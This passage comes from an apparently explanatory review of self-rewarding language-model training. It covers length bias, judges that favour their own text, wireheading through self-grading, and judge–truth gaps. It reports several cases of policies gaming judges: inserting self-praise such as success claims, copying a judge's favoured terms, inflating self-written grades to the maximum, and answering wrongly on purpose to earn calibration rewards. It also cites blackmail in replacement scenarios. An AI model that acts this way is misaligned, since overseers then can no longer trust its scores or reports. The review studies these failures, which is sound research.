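If $\rho$ is 0, A wins and D loses, so the winner is 1,400 characters longer than the loser. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the top group includes every answer that scores at least 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 4.3, and the bottom group includes every answer that scores 3.9 or less. B now wins because it is shorter than A, and C loses because it is longer than D, so the winner is 600 characters shorter than the loser.

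Length control weakens the signal about quality, because the difference in score between winner and loser falls from 1.0 to 0.6. A small $\rho$ may change nothing. At $\rho = 0.1$, the cut-offs are 4.5 and 3.7, so A and D still form the pair.

Wu and colleagues, who devised the rule, tested different values of $\rho$ in the fourth round of the run without judge training. They also tried a cruder filter that discards any pair whose winner is longer than 2,500 characters.

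| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fourth round | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| $\rho$ = 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho$ = 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho$ = 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Length filter only | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

Without the rule, answers grew longer and the raw win rate rose, but the length-controlled rate didn't. A higher $\rho$ shortened the answers and lowered the raw win rate. The length-controlled rate rose slightly with $\rho$, but its three values differ by only 1.2 points after a single round, so the rise may be chance.

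The filter kept length nearly steady but lowered both win rates. It removes the longest winning outputs, along with whatever the policy could have learned from them, but it leaves the judge's preference for length in the remaining pairs.

In their run without judge training, Wu and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0 for the first three rounds and used the length filter only in the first. Average output length stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters in those rounds, a milder effect than the "length explosion" they say results from choosing pairs by score alone.

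One possible reason is that the starting model already wrote about 1,900 characters per answer. Another is that in the second and third rounds, the researchers kept checkpoints from the first or second of ten passes through the data.

The run with judge training needed stronger control. Wu and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.32 in its second and third rounds, and average length still rose to 2,064. In the fourth round, a $\rho$ of 0.4 brought it down to 2,003, while turning the rule off raised it to 2,212.

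The two runs' final win rates are harder to compare because the run with judge training also had stricter length control from the second round on. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in the other run's last round closed little of the gap, but Wu and colleagues don't report testing stricter control in its earlier rounds.

The meta-judge also tended to choose the longer of two judgments, so training on its choices would have trained the judge to write longer ones. Because the judge and the policy share weights, this could make the policy's answers longer too. Wu and colleagues therefore discarded pairs in which the winning judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second.

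### Subtracting length from the reward

DICE instead subtracts a penalty for length before it ranks the answers:

$$r_{\text{LR}}=\beta\,\Delta-\alpha\,|y|$$

The first term is the model's own reward. As in the DPO loss, $\Delta$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since the reference model. In the second term, $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. In the first round, an $\alpha$ of 0.023 changed the difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

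They then trained Zephyr 7B, an open chat model based on Mistral 7B, with no penalty, with this penalty and with twice the penalty.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.69% | 10.71% | not given |
| No penalty | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| Balanced penalty | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| Double penalty | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

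With no penalty, the raw win rate rose by 4.7 points, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.6. The balanced penalty improved both rates, so correcting the pairs seems to have helped the policy learn something besides length. The double penalty shortened the answers to 876 characters and lost much of that gain. A policy can therefore also exploit a length penalty by leaving out useful content.

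Putting the penalty in the DPO loss instead of the reward worked less well. At the stronger of two settings, outputs averaged 2,030 characters, close to the result with balanced pairs, but the length-controlled win rate was only 16.0%. The evidence for DICE is still limited because Chen and colleagues tuned other settings on the same benchmark.

Training on length-balanced pairs didn't keep the models improving either. In the full version of DICE, which also mixes in examples from an existing preference dataset, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose to 20.7% after two rounds and fell to 14.0% after the third. A Llama 3 model's rate rose to 27.6%, then fell to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline.

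### Is growing length a sign of hacking?

In Zhou's maths experiments, judges came to accept more wrong answers from both Qwen and Gemma policies, but answer length changed in opposite directions for the two. The wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted became shorter on average after a round of training. They were tidy but contained arithmetic errors, and a length penalty would not have discouraged them. Zhou's format suppressed written reasoning in these runs, which probably left less room for padding.

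Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, wrote more when its scores inflated. Zhou ran the training loop five times with different random seeds. In the three runs with inflated scores, the share of outputs cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the other two, it ended at 12% and 23%. Length was a useful warning in this set-up, although outputs also seem to have grown longer in the run that ended at 23%, where scores did not inflate.

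Longer answers can also be better. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that gives each conversation its own list of criteria. The reward depends on how many criteria a response meets. A longer response can meet more of them, so even an accurate judge may reward length.

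The researchers compared a frozen copy of the starting model with a live judge, which changes during training. Responses grew to the limit of 6,144 tokens (word fragments) under both judges, though sooner under the live one, so the growth didn't require a changing judge.

GPT-4.1, which took no part in this training, scored the models on harder questions. The score rose from 0.147 before training to 0.446 with the frozen judge and as high as 0.500 with the live one. The live-judge run kept improving after its responses had reached the length limit, so longer responses can't explain all of its gain. Its responses became more complete but also less concise, clear and readable.

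Some reinforcement learning methods now include length control. *SERL* (2025), in which the model compares its own answers in pairs, gives shorter winners a larger reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that its full method kept response length stable, but that responses grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty. Under ordinary GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing as the model stopped writing out its reasoning.

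Length can change sharply even when no judge scores the answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the model was rewarded for giving the correct label and following the required format. Late in training, its responses grew much longer and its rewards fell. The responses then shrank to nine tokens and the rewards recovered. The researchers call this reward hacking because the model had learned to skip the reasoning.

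Steady growth in length is ambiguous too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes "length inertia" in reinforcement learning for reasoning, where responses kept growing even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), median length fell in a similar way whether the rewards were accurate or the researchers had deliberately added errors, so the length curves alone would not have shown which runs had the faulty reward.

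## Do models favour or praise their own outputs when they are the judge?

Language models from 2023 and early 2024 tended to show *self-preference*, meaning that as judges they scored their own text above equally good text by others. More recently, developers have reported a policy that learned *self-praise*, which means it described its own output as successful because the judge rewarded such claims. The two problems are separate, since a judge without self-preference can still reward self-praise.

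### Do models recognize their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized news articles from two datasets that also contain human-written summaries. Each model was then shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In one test it chose the summary it rated as better, and in another it chose the one it identified as its own. The researchers ran each comparison with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

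GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

The models' preferences also contradicted each other. Suppose GPT-4 favours its own summaries over GPT-3.5's with 70% confidence, while GPT-3.5 favours its own over GPT-4's with 45% confidence. If the judges agreed about quality, these figures would add up to 100%, not 115%. In the experiment, the total exceeded 100% for every pair of models. This suggests self-preference without relying on human ratings, although it can't show which model in a pair is biased.

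A model could favour its own summaries without recognizing them, because it writes the kind of summary it rates highly. To find out whether recognition matters, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it along a roughly straight line. Models trained on unrelated properties, such as length or vowel count, fell on the same line.

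The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. They trained each model to pick its own summary from a pair, and the model may have kept picking it regardless of the question.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by changing only the prompt. The researchers labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. So an authorship label can influence a judge, but the judge in a self-rewarding loop normally doesn't see one.

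Yuan and colleagues' judge also graded answers one at a time, which makes it harder for a model to recognise its own. When Panickssery and colleagues showed the models single summaries, only GPT-4 could usefully distinguish its own from others'. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still tended to score their own summaries higher, while Llama 2 scored summaries from all sources about the same.

Llama 2's pairwise choices are not very informative either, because it reversed 89% of them when the order of the options changed, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4. The results may also depend on the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering study in which GPT-4 showed less self-preference than GPT-3.5, the opposite of their own finding.

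### Self-ratings over ten rounds of revision

A model can become less accurate at judging its own work as it revises. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models write an answer, then list its faults and rewrite it over ten rounds. The model kept a rewrite only if it gave the new version a higher score. As in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, the model's weights did not change.

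The researchers define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own output, $\hat\theta_i$, and the output's true quality, $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\big)$$

Translations start at 0 and lose one point for each minor error and five for each major one, to a minimum of −25. A bias of 10 therefore means the model overlooks the equivalent of two major errors per translation.

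Because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, Xu and colleagues also measured how lopsided the errors were. Take every pair of errors, including each error paired with itself. If $D$ is the average size of the difference between the two errors and $S$ is the average size of their sum, the distance skewness around zero is

$$\text{dSkew}=1-\frac{D}{S}$$

Errors of +5 and −5 give a skewness of 0. Errors of +5 and +10 give 0.83, because the model overrates both outputs.

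The table shows results for Yoruba-to-English translations. The measure of quality is one graduate student's scores on a sample of 50 examples.

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before revision | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

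The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations. In one example, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Its two revisions replaced "At this point" with "Currently" and then "Presently", and made other small changes, but did not fix the main mistakes. The score GPT-4 gave its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score began and ended at −11.

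The rule for keeping rewrites probably explains part of the growing bias. Among rewrites that are no better, the loop keeps those the model happens to overrate and discards those it underrates. Repeating this step inflates the surviving version's score even if the model does not favour its own text.

Some of the improvement was real. The translations became more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. In another task, the models had to write a text that included about 30 given concepts. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included them all rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, but the model's own estimate rose much faster.

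The effect may be weaker in larger models. Llama 2 70B's bias levelled off after five rounds of translation, while the bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

### Is it self-preference or general leniency?

The bias formula compares a model's scores for its own outputs with their true quality, not with its scores for other authors' work. A judge that overrated everyone's work would therefore also show a large bias.

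To help distinguish self-preference from general leniency, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini score 100 translations by Madlad-400, a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated these translations on average, so they were not lenient towards every system.

Each model then paraphrased the translations in its own style, with instructions not to try to improve them. All three models overrated the paraphrased versions more than the originals. Quality had mostly fallen, according to an automatic measure that compared the translations with human references.

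The researchers conclude that models favour text in their own style. This is plausible, but paraphrasing may also have made the translations more fluent in ways that any judge would like. Having each model score the other models' paraphrases would help distinguish a preference for its own style from a preference for fluent text.

### When does self-preference change what the policy learns?

In a self-rewarding loop, the model normally writes all the candidate answers, so raising all their scores by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. A bias towards its own text can affect the ranking only if it raises some answers' scores more than others', for example because their wording is more typical of the model.

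The following invented example has three answers to one prompt, each scored out of five.

| Answer | Fair score | With the same bonus for all | With a bonus for familiar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate but unusually worded | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| B, slightly less accurate, in the model's usual style | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| C, inaccurate, in a fairly typical style | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With the fair scores, A and C form the preference pair. Adding 0.5 to every score does not change the pair. When the bonus depends on style, B gets 0.6 extra and A only 0.1, so B replaces A as the winner. DPO then trains the policy towards the less accurate answer.

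GRPO gives a similar result. The fair scores become +1.02 for A, +0.34 for B and −1.36 for C. With the style bonus, B gets +1.22, C gets −1.22, and A, the best answer, gets 0, so training no longer reinforces it.

A style bonus is most likely to change which answer wins when the answers are close in quality. For example, a 0.5 difference in the bonus outweighs a 0.2 difference in the fair score. The problem could therefore grow during training if the gap between winning and losing answers shrinks, as it did in Wang, Wang and colleagues' runs of the ordinary loop.

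The judging prompt can also encourage a preference for the model's usual style. Yuan and colleagues' rubric gives its fourth point only to answers that clearly come from an AI assistant. An accurate answer that reads as if a human expert wrote it could lose that point.

Even a uniform bonus can affect which answers are used for training when there is a fixed cut-off. One of Yuan and colleagues' experiments kept only answers with a perfect score of 5, so a bonus for every answer would let more weak ones through. If some candidates come from people or other models, a bonus for the policy's own text also changes the ranking.

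Xu and colleagues tested the selection step of a self-rewarding loop without training the models. They had three open models each write several translations of the same sentences and score them, then measured how self-bias changed as the number of samples grew.

| Samples per sentence | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
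| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The researchers see this as self-bias growing during self-rewarding. But choosing the highest of many scores would inflate the result even if the judge were fair on average. Suppose a judge overrates half of a set of equally good translations by five points and underrates the other half by five. Its average error is zero, but whenever a sample includes an overrated translation, the judge will pick one of those as the best.

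So the table is weak evidence that the models favoured text because it was their own. It does show that generating more candidates can put more of the judge's mistakes into the training data, whatever causes those mistakes.

### Answers that praise themselves

Self-praise can affect a ranking because some answers contain it and others don't. Suppose four answers are equally good, but one adds a sentence claiming that it meets every requirement. If the judge gives that answer 3.5 and the others 3, GRPO makes the policy more likely to write such claims.

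Once all the answers in a group include the claim, their scores are equal again and GRPO no longer reinforces it. But GRPO doesn't penalise it either, so the policy keeps making the claim and its average score stays half a point too high.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports self-praise in practice. Its model simulates the software that an AI agent uses, such as a terminal or a website, by predicting what the software would return after the agent's latest action. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

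The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's prompt that led to higher scores. Neither made the simulation more accurate. Real software also prints success messages, which may make this self-praise hard for a judge to spot.

Zuo and colleagues took three measures against it:

- The judge sees only the predicted output, so it can't be swayed by praise in the policy's reasoning.
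- For content with a single correct form, the judge requires an exact match and gives no credit for praise.
- On some examples, a program checks the prediction and supplies part of the reward.

The first measure doesn't address praise inside the prediction itself, and the second doesn't cover content that can vary. Praise can't affect the program's score, but that score has limited influence on the reward. The judge's average is multiplied by five, giving up to 25 points, and the program awards either 0 or 25. The judge's score and the program's are then combined in a ratio of nine to one. If this means a weighted sum, one extra point from the judge on every criterion raises the reward by 4.5, while failing the program's check lowers it by only 2.5.

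In describing the reward, Zuo and colleagues call the grader an "LLM judge" and don't identify it as the policy. The case therefore shows that a policy can learn self-praise from a language model's scores, but not that a model learned it by judging its own outputs. Their description of the problem also doesn't include how often the phrases appeared or how many points they added.

They cite *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) for the idea that policies exploit a judge's biases in this way. It is a survey rather than an experiment, and it describes in general terms how a policy can find a judge's blind spots and use tailored formatting or hidden instructions to win approval. Some of its evidence comes from deliberate attacks, in which researchers wrote or optimized text to mislead a judge. The survey notes that these attacks don't show that a policy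 would learn the same behaviour in training.

### Copying the judge's favourite words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a related case in which the policy's weights never changed. One language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that reviewed contracts and company policies. The agent explained each finding, and a judge checked whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's. All the models came from one proprietary family released in 2026.

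The judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, so the optimizer rewrote the instructions to make the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

The added vocabulary may have helped poor explanations pass, but it could also have corrected some unfair rejections. Wahi also found that this type of judge had rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the original 23.1% may have been too low. The agent's precision didn't change, so it got no better at finding defects, but precision doesn't measure how many of its explanations were sound.

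The evidence is also limited in scale. Wahi is the sole author of this field report, the test sets ranged from 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run.

A new instruction in the prompt can add the same passage to every answer at once, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen wording that the policy already sometimes produces. Wahi's case shows that words the judge scores highly could earn a large reward, but not how readily a policy would learn to use them through training.

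Neither Wahi nor Zuo and colleagues measured how self-praise changes over rounds of self-rewarding training. An experimenter could do so by saving the answers from each round, making copies without the self-praising sentences, and having one frozen judge score both versions. The difference in scores would show how many points the praise added. Each round's own judge could then score the same two sets, to test whether later judges add more points for self-praise.

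## What happens when a model's reward is the grade it writes for itself?

When a model's reward is the grade it writes under its own answer, training pushes the grade towards the maximum and gives the model little reason to improve the answer. This is the extreme case of self-praise, because the model no longer has to persuade a separate judge. Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models this way in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, and the grades inflated. But most self-rewarding loops give the judge a separate prompt, which makes high scores harder to get.

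### Wireheading and other reward hacking

The word *wireheading* goes back to experiments in the 1950s on rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres. The rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat and sleep. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies the word to AI systems that tamper with whatever produces their reward, such as a system that plays a board game and interferes with the sensor counting its score.

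Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking in which the system manipulates the reward measurement itself. In other reward hacking, they write, the measurement works as designed but captures the developer's goal badly. They argue that other reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a design that keeps the system from controlling its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) draws a similar line between reward gaming and reward tampering.

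It isn't obvious which side of that line self-grading falls on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear case of tampering. An agent on a grid should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area, but its rewards start out wrong, at +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Visiting the user would correct both rewards, but the agent can earn more by stepping on a tile that changes the diamond's reward to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

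A self-grading model can raise its reward without changing the training program. The program copies the written grade into the reward, as the developer intended, so inflating the grade could count as gaming a badly chosen reward. But it counts as tampering if the model's grading is treated as part of the reward function and the developer assumed the grades would be honest. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tampering depends on such choices.

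One proposed remedy is for an agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function later. This wouldn't help with self-grading, because the rule that the reward equals the written grade never changes.

### Why the highest grade pays best

Africa and Ting describe self-grading as a decision process. The state $s$ is the prompt and any history. The model's action is a pair $(y,g)$, where $y$ is its answer and $g$ is a grade between 0 and 1. The developer cares about the answer's true quality, $R^*(s,y)$, but the model receives

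$$\tilde R = g$$

Suppose the model's answers to a certain kind of question deserve a grade of 0.6 on average. Its expected reward is 0.6 if it grades them honestly, but it can get a reward of 1.0 for every answer by always writing 1.0.

Africa and Ting prove a more general result, for an agent that acts over many steps and receives rewards based on what it observes, not on the true state of the world. They divide actions into *task actions*, which affect the observed reward only by changing the state, and others that affect it directly. Their lemma assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there is a wireheading action $a_w$ with three properties:

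- It gives an expected reward of 1 in every state.
- Every task action gives an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- The agent can always choose $a_w$.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then making the most profitable choices. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent that always chooses $a_w$ earns $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total. An agent that starts with a task action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on that step and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. The first total equals 1 plus $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the later rewards cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. For any task action $a$, that leaves

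$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;1-r_{\text{task}}\;>\;0$$

If $r_{\text{task}}$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, wireheading earns 10 and the alternative earns at most 9.6. The advantage is 0.4, the same as in the one-step example.

The proof is correct, but its assumptions almost contain its conclusion. If one action always gives the maximum reward and every task action gives less, the first action is obviously better on any single step. The proof adds only that later rewards can't reverse this.

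The lemma predicts inflated grades but not worse answers, because a correct answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1. When an honest grade would already be 1, as for a sum the model always gets right, the second assumption fails and inflating the grade can't increase the reward. The lemma identifies the behaviour that gets the most reward, but it can't show whether a given training run will find that behaviour. With self-grading, training seems likely to find it, since the model only has to write a top grade more often.

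### Africa and Ting's experiment

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- **Control.** An external measure of correctness or quality supplies the reward.
- **Honest.** The model answers and then grades itself, but the reward ignores the grade and comes from the external measure.
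- **Selfgrade.** The model answers and grades itself in the same way, and the grade is the reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so the model met each example five times. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO. It compares each reward $r$ with a running average of earlier rewards, $b$, and changes the model's weights in the direction

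$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(g\mid x,y)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets concerns the answer and the second concerns the grade. Suppose the running average $b$ is 0.7. In the Selfgrade condition, a grade of 1.0 gives $r-b=0.3$, so both the answer and the grade become more probable. A grade of 0.6 gives $r-b=-0.1$ and makes both less probable. Once nearly every grade is 1.0, the running average is also close to 1.0, so $r-b$ is close to zero and learning almost stops, however good or bad the answers are.

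The researchers define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation reached 0.41 on summarization, two to three times the level on arithmetic. The reward on summarization rose close to 1.0, while accuracy levelled off at around 0.5. In the Honest condition, inflation stayed between −0.02 and +0.03, and the researchers conclude that self-grading is safe when the grade doesn't affect the reward.

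Mistral learned to do the arithmetic even as its grades inflated. This fits the decision process, in which the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A model can keep a skill it already has, or even improve by chance, while its grades become useless as a measure of that skill.

### What the inflation figures measure

Inflation depends on the external measure as well as on the model's grades. If a summary deserves 0.75 but a strict measure gives it 0.5, an honest grade of 0.75 looks inflated by 0.25. Strictness alone can't explain this result, though, because inflation stayed near zero in the Honest condition, which used the same measure.

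The gap between conditions can also come from both higher grades and worse summaries. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average grade and average accuracy are both 0.7 in the Honest condition, but 0.91 and 0.5 in the Selfgrade condition. Inflation in the Selfgrade condition is then 0.41, of which 0.21 comes from higher grades and 0.20 from worse summaries.

Africa and Ting interpret the greater inflation on summarization as a sign that ambiguous tasks encourage wireheading, but lower accuracy is a simpler explanation. Once every grade is 1, inflation equals 1 minus accuracy, so it is largest where accuracy is lowest. A model that always gave itself full marks would show inflation of 0.2 on a task where its accuracy was 80% and 0.5 where it was 50%, even if both tasks were equally clear-cut. Separating the effects of ambiguity and difficulty would require comparing an ambiguous task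 with a clear-cut one on which the models start with equal accuracy.

Llama inflated its grades sooner and more strongly than Mistral, which Africa and Ting also see as support for the idea that wireheading grows with scale. But the models have 8 and 7 billion parameters and come from different developers, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of size. Africa and Ting caution that much larger models might resist grade inflation or find subtler ways to exploit it.

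The Honest condition both stops the grade from affecting the reward and replaces that reward with the external measure. Any advantage in answer quality may therefore come from having an accurate reward rather than from taking the grade out of the model's control. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether a judge with separate weights would prevent the problem. A more informative comparison would keep the answer and grade as they are but take the reward from a second call to the same model, given only the question and the answer.

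The name "Honest" is also misleading, because nothing in that condition rewards honesty. The reward depends only on the answer, so a given answer earns the same reward whatever grade the model gives it. Training therefore doesn't consistently push the grades up or down, and a model that began overconfident would probably stay that way.

A developer can instead reward the model for grading accurately, but that can go wrong too. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) study models that write both an answer and their confidence in it in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They show that a badly designed reward can give a model an incentive to answer incorrectly, because it is easy to state an accurate confidence in an answer that is certainly wrong.

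Suppose the reward is $1-(c-z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that tries to answer correctly and has a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 0.6, which earns 0.76 on average. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0, it earns 1. An extra point for each correct answer removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then earns 1.36 on average while the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

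### Why a fresh prompt changes the problem

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model writes its answer in one call and scores it in another. During the first call, it can affect its score only through the text of the answer, so it can't simply choose a 5. The lemma's assumptions then fail unless the same text gets full marks on every question.

Such text may exist for a weak judge, and even a stronger judge has a more limited version of the problem. Zhou found that a reference-free judge in a separate prompt accepted more wrong answers after training had changed how they were written. But the policy has to discover what persuades such a judge, which may differ from question to question, whereas a policy that grades itself can write the same top grade every time.

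The two arrangements also train the model differently. Let $S_\theta(x,y)$ be the average score that a model with weights $\theta$ gives an answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If the same weights write and score the answers, the average reward can rise in two ways, which appear as separate terms in its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[S_\theta(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[S_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta S_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

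The first term makes high-scoring answers more probable, and the second makes the model score its existing answers more generously. REINFORCE uses both terms in the Selfgrade condition because it reinforces the words of the grade along with those of the answer. When the score comes from a separate prompt, GRPO and DPO normally treat it as a fixed number, so they use only the first term.

The model's judging can still drift during training because the same weights produce both the answers and the grades. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which describes a method for training a model on its own checks of its answers, warns that ordinary training does not favor better answers over more lenient judging when both raise the reward. This risk is greatest when training reinforces the verdicts as well as the answers.

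A written score can also shape training without being the reward. *S3Gym* (2026) tests whether agents can improve by scoring their own actions, and the scores help determine which attempts go into the training data. Checked against the environment's rewards, the scores were only partly reliable, and less so when success depended on hidden rules, an opponent's strategy or the exact positions of several objects. If the training examples included the scores along with the actions, selecting high-scoring attempts would also teach the model to write high scores, much as using the scores as the reward would.

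Separate judging calls can produce a useful reward. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar et al., 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen 3.6-27B on verdicts from the same model. The judge decided which criteria on a list each response met and which of the eight sections of a document on desired behaviour it followed. The reward was the share of criteria met multiplied by the share of sections followed, so a response that met four of five criteria and followed seven of eight sections earned 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. The judge saw the response but not the reasoning that led to it.

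The trained model did better on safety tests outside its training tasks. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using software tools, its harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.9. In scenarios where an email agent faced replacement, the rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 9.0%. A model that had only learned to get high grades from itself would be unlikely to improve this much on tests it did not grade.

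The choice of what to judge still mattered. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only compliance with the document, the harm score rose to 26.7, worse than before training. The gains did not depend on reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate the best of 16 responses, chosen by the same judge, had nearly the same harm score as the reinforcement-learning version and a lower rate of unethical actions, at 3.8%.

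## How far can a self-judge's score depart from correctness?

A judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, but it can come close to that limit. In Zhou's experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model passed 94% of its own answers to grade-school maths problems, though only 20% were correct. About two-thirds of that gap existed before training, and training on the model's own verdicts added the rest.

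### How Zhou's experiment worked

Zhou used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and problems from GSM8K. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The policy answers 128 training questions, four times each.
2. The same model sees the question and one answer, without a reference solution, and scores the answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more is a pass.
3. If a question has both passing and failing answers, one of each becomes a preference pair.
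4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

The main audit used the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, none of which appeared in training. A program checked each final answer against the answer key. The *judge–truth gap* is the judge's pass rate minus the accuracy measured by this check.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by switching off its usual step-by-step thinking and requiring it to reply with a short data record containing its final answer and its working. The instructions listed the answer first, so a policy that followed that order gave its answer before working it out. The 4-billion-parameter model got 21% of the test questions right in this format, compared with 93% when it could reason freely.

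The judge also had little room to reason. Its prompt included an instruction to solve the problem independently, but its reply was limited to 256 tokens and gave the score before the explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't test the best judgment the model could give.

### Calculating the gap from the judge's errors

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer, which happens at the false-positive rate $f$, or reject a correct one, which happens at the false-negative rate $n$. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, the judge's pass rate is

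$$p = a(1-n) + (1-a)f$$

The first term counts the correct answers that pass and the second counts the wrong ones. Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - an$$

The gap grows when the judge passes wrong answers and shrinks when it fails correct ones. The table applies the formula to the 4-billion-parameter model, using Zhou's figures for accuracy and error rates.

| Quantity | Before training | After a round of training |
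|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Calculated pass rate | 71.6% | 91.8% |
| Calculated gap | 50.7 points | 71.6 points |

The error rates come from the most conservative of Zhou's three runs. Across all three, the pass rate after training averaged 93.8% and the gap averaged 73.5 points.

Only the 22-point increase in the pass rate counts as inflation. The other 51 points of the gap were there at the start, which shows that the judge was already poor at spotting wrong answers.

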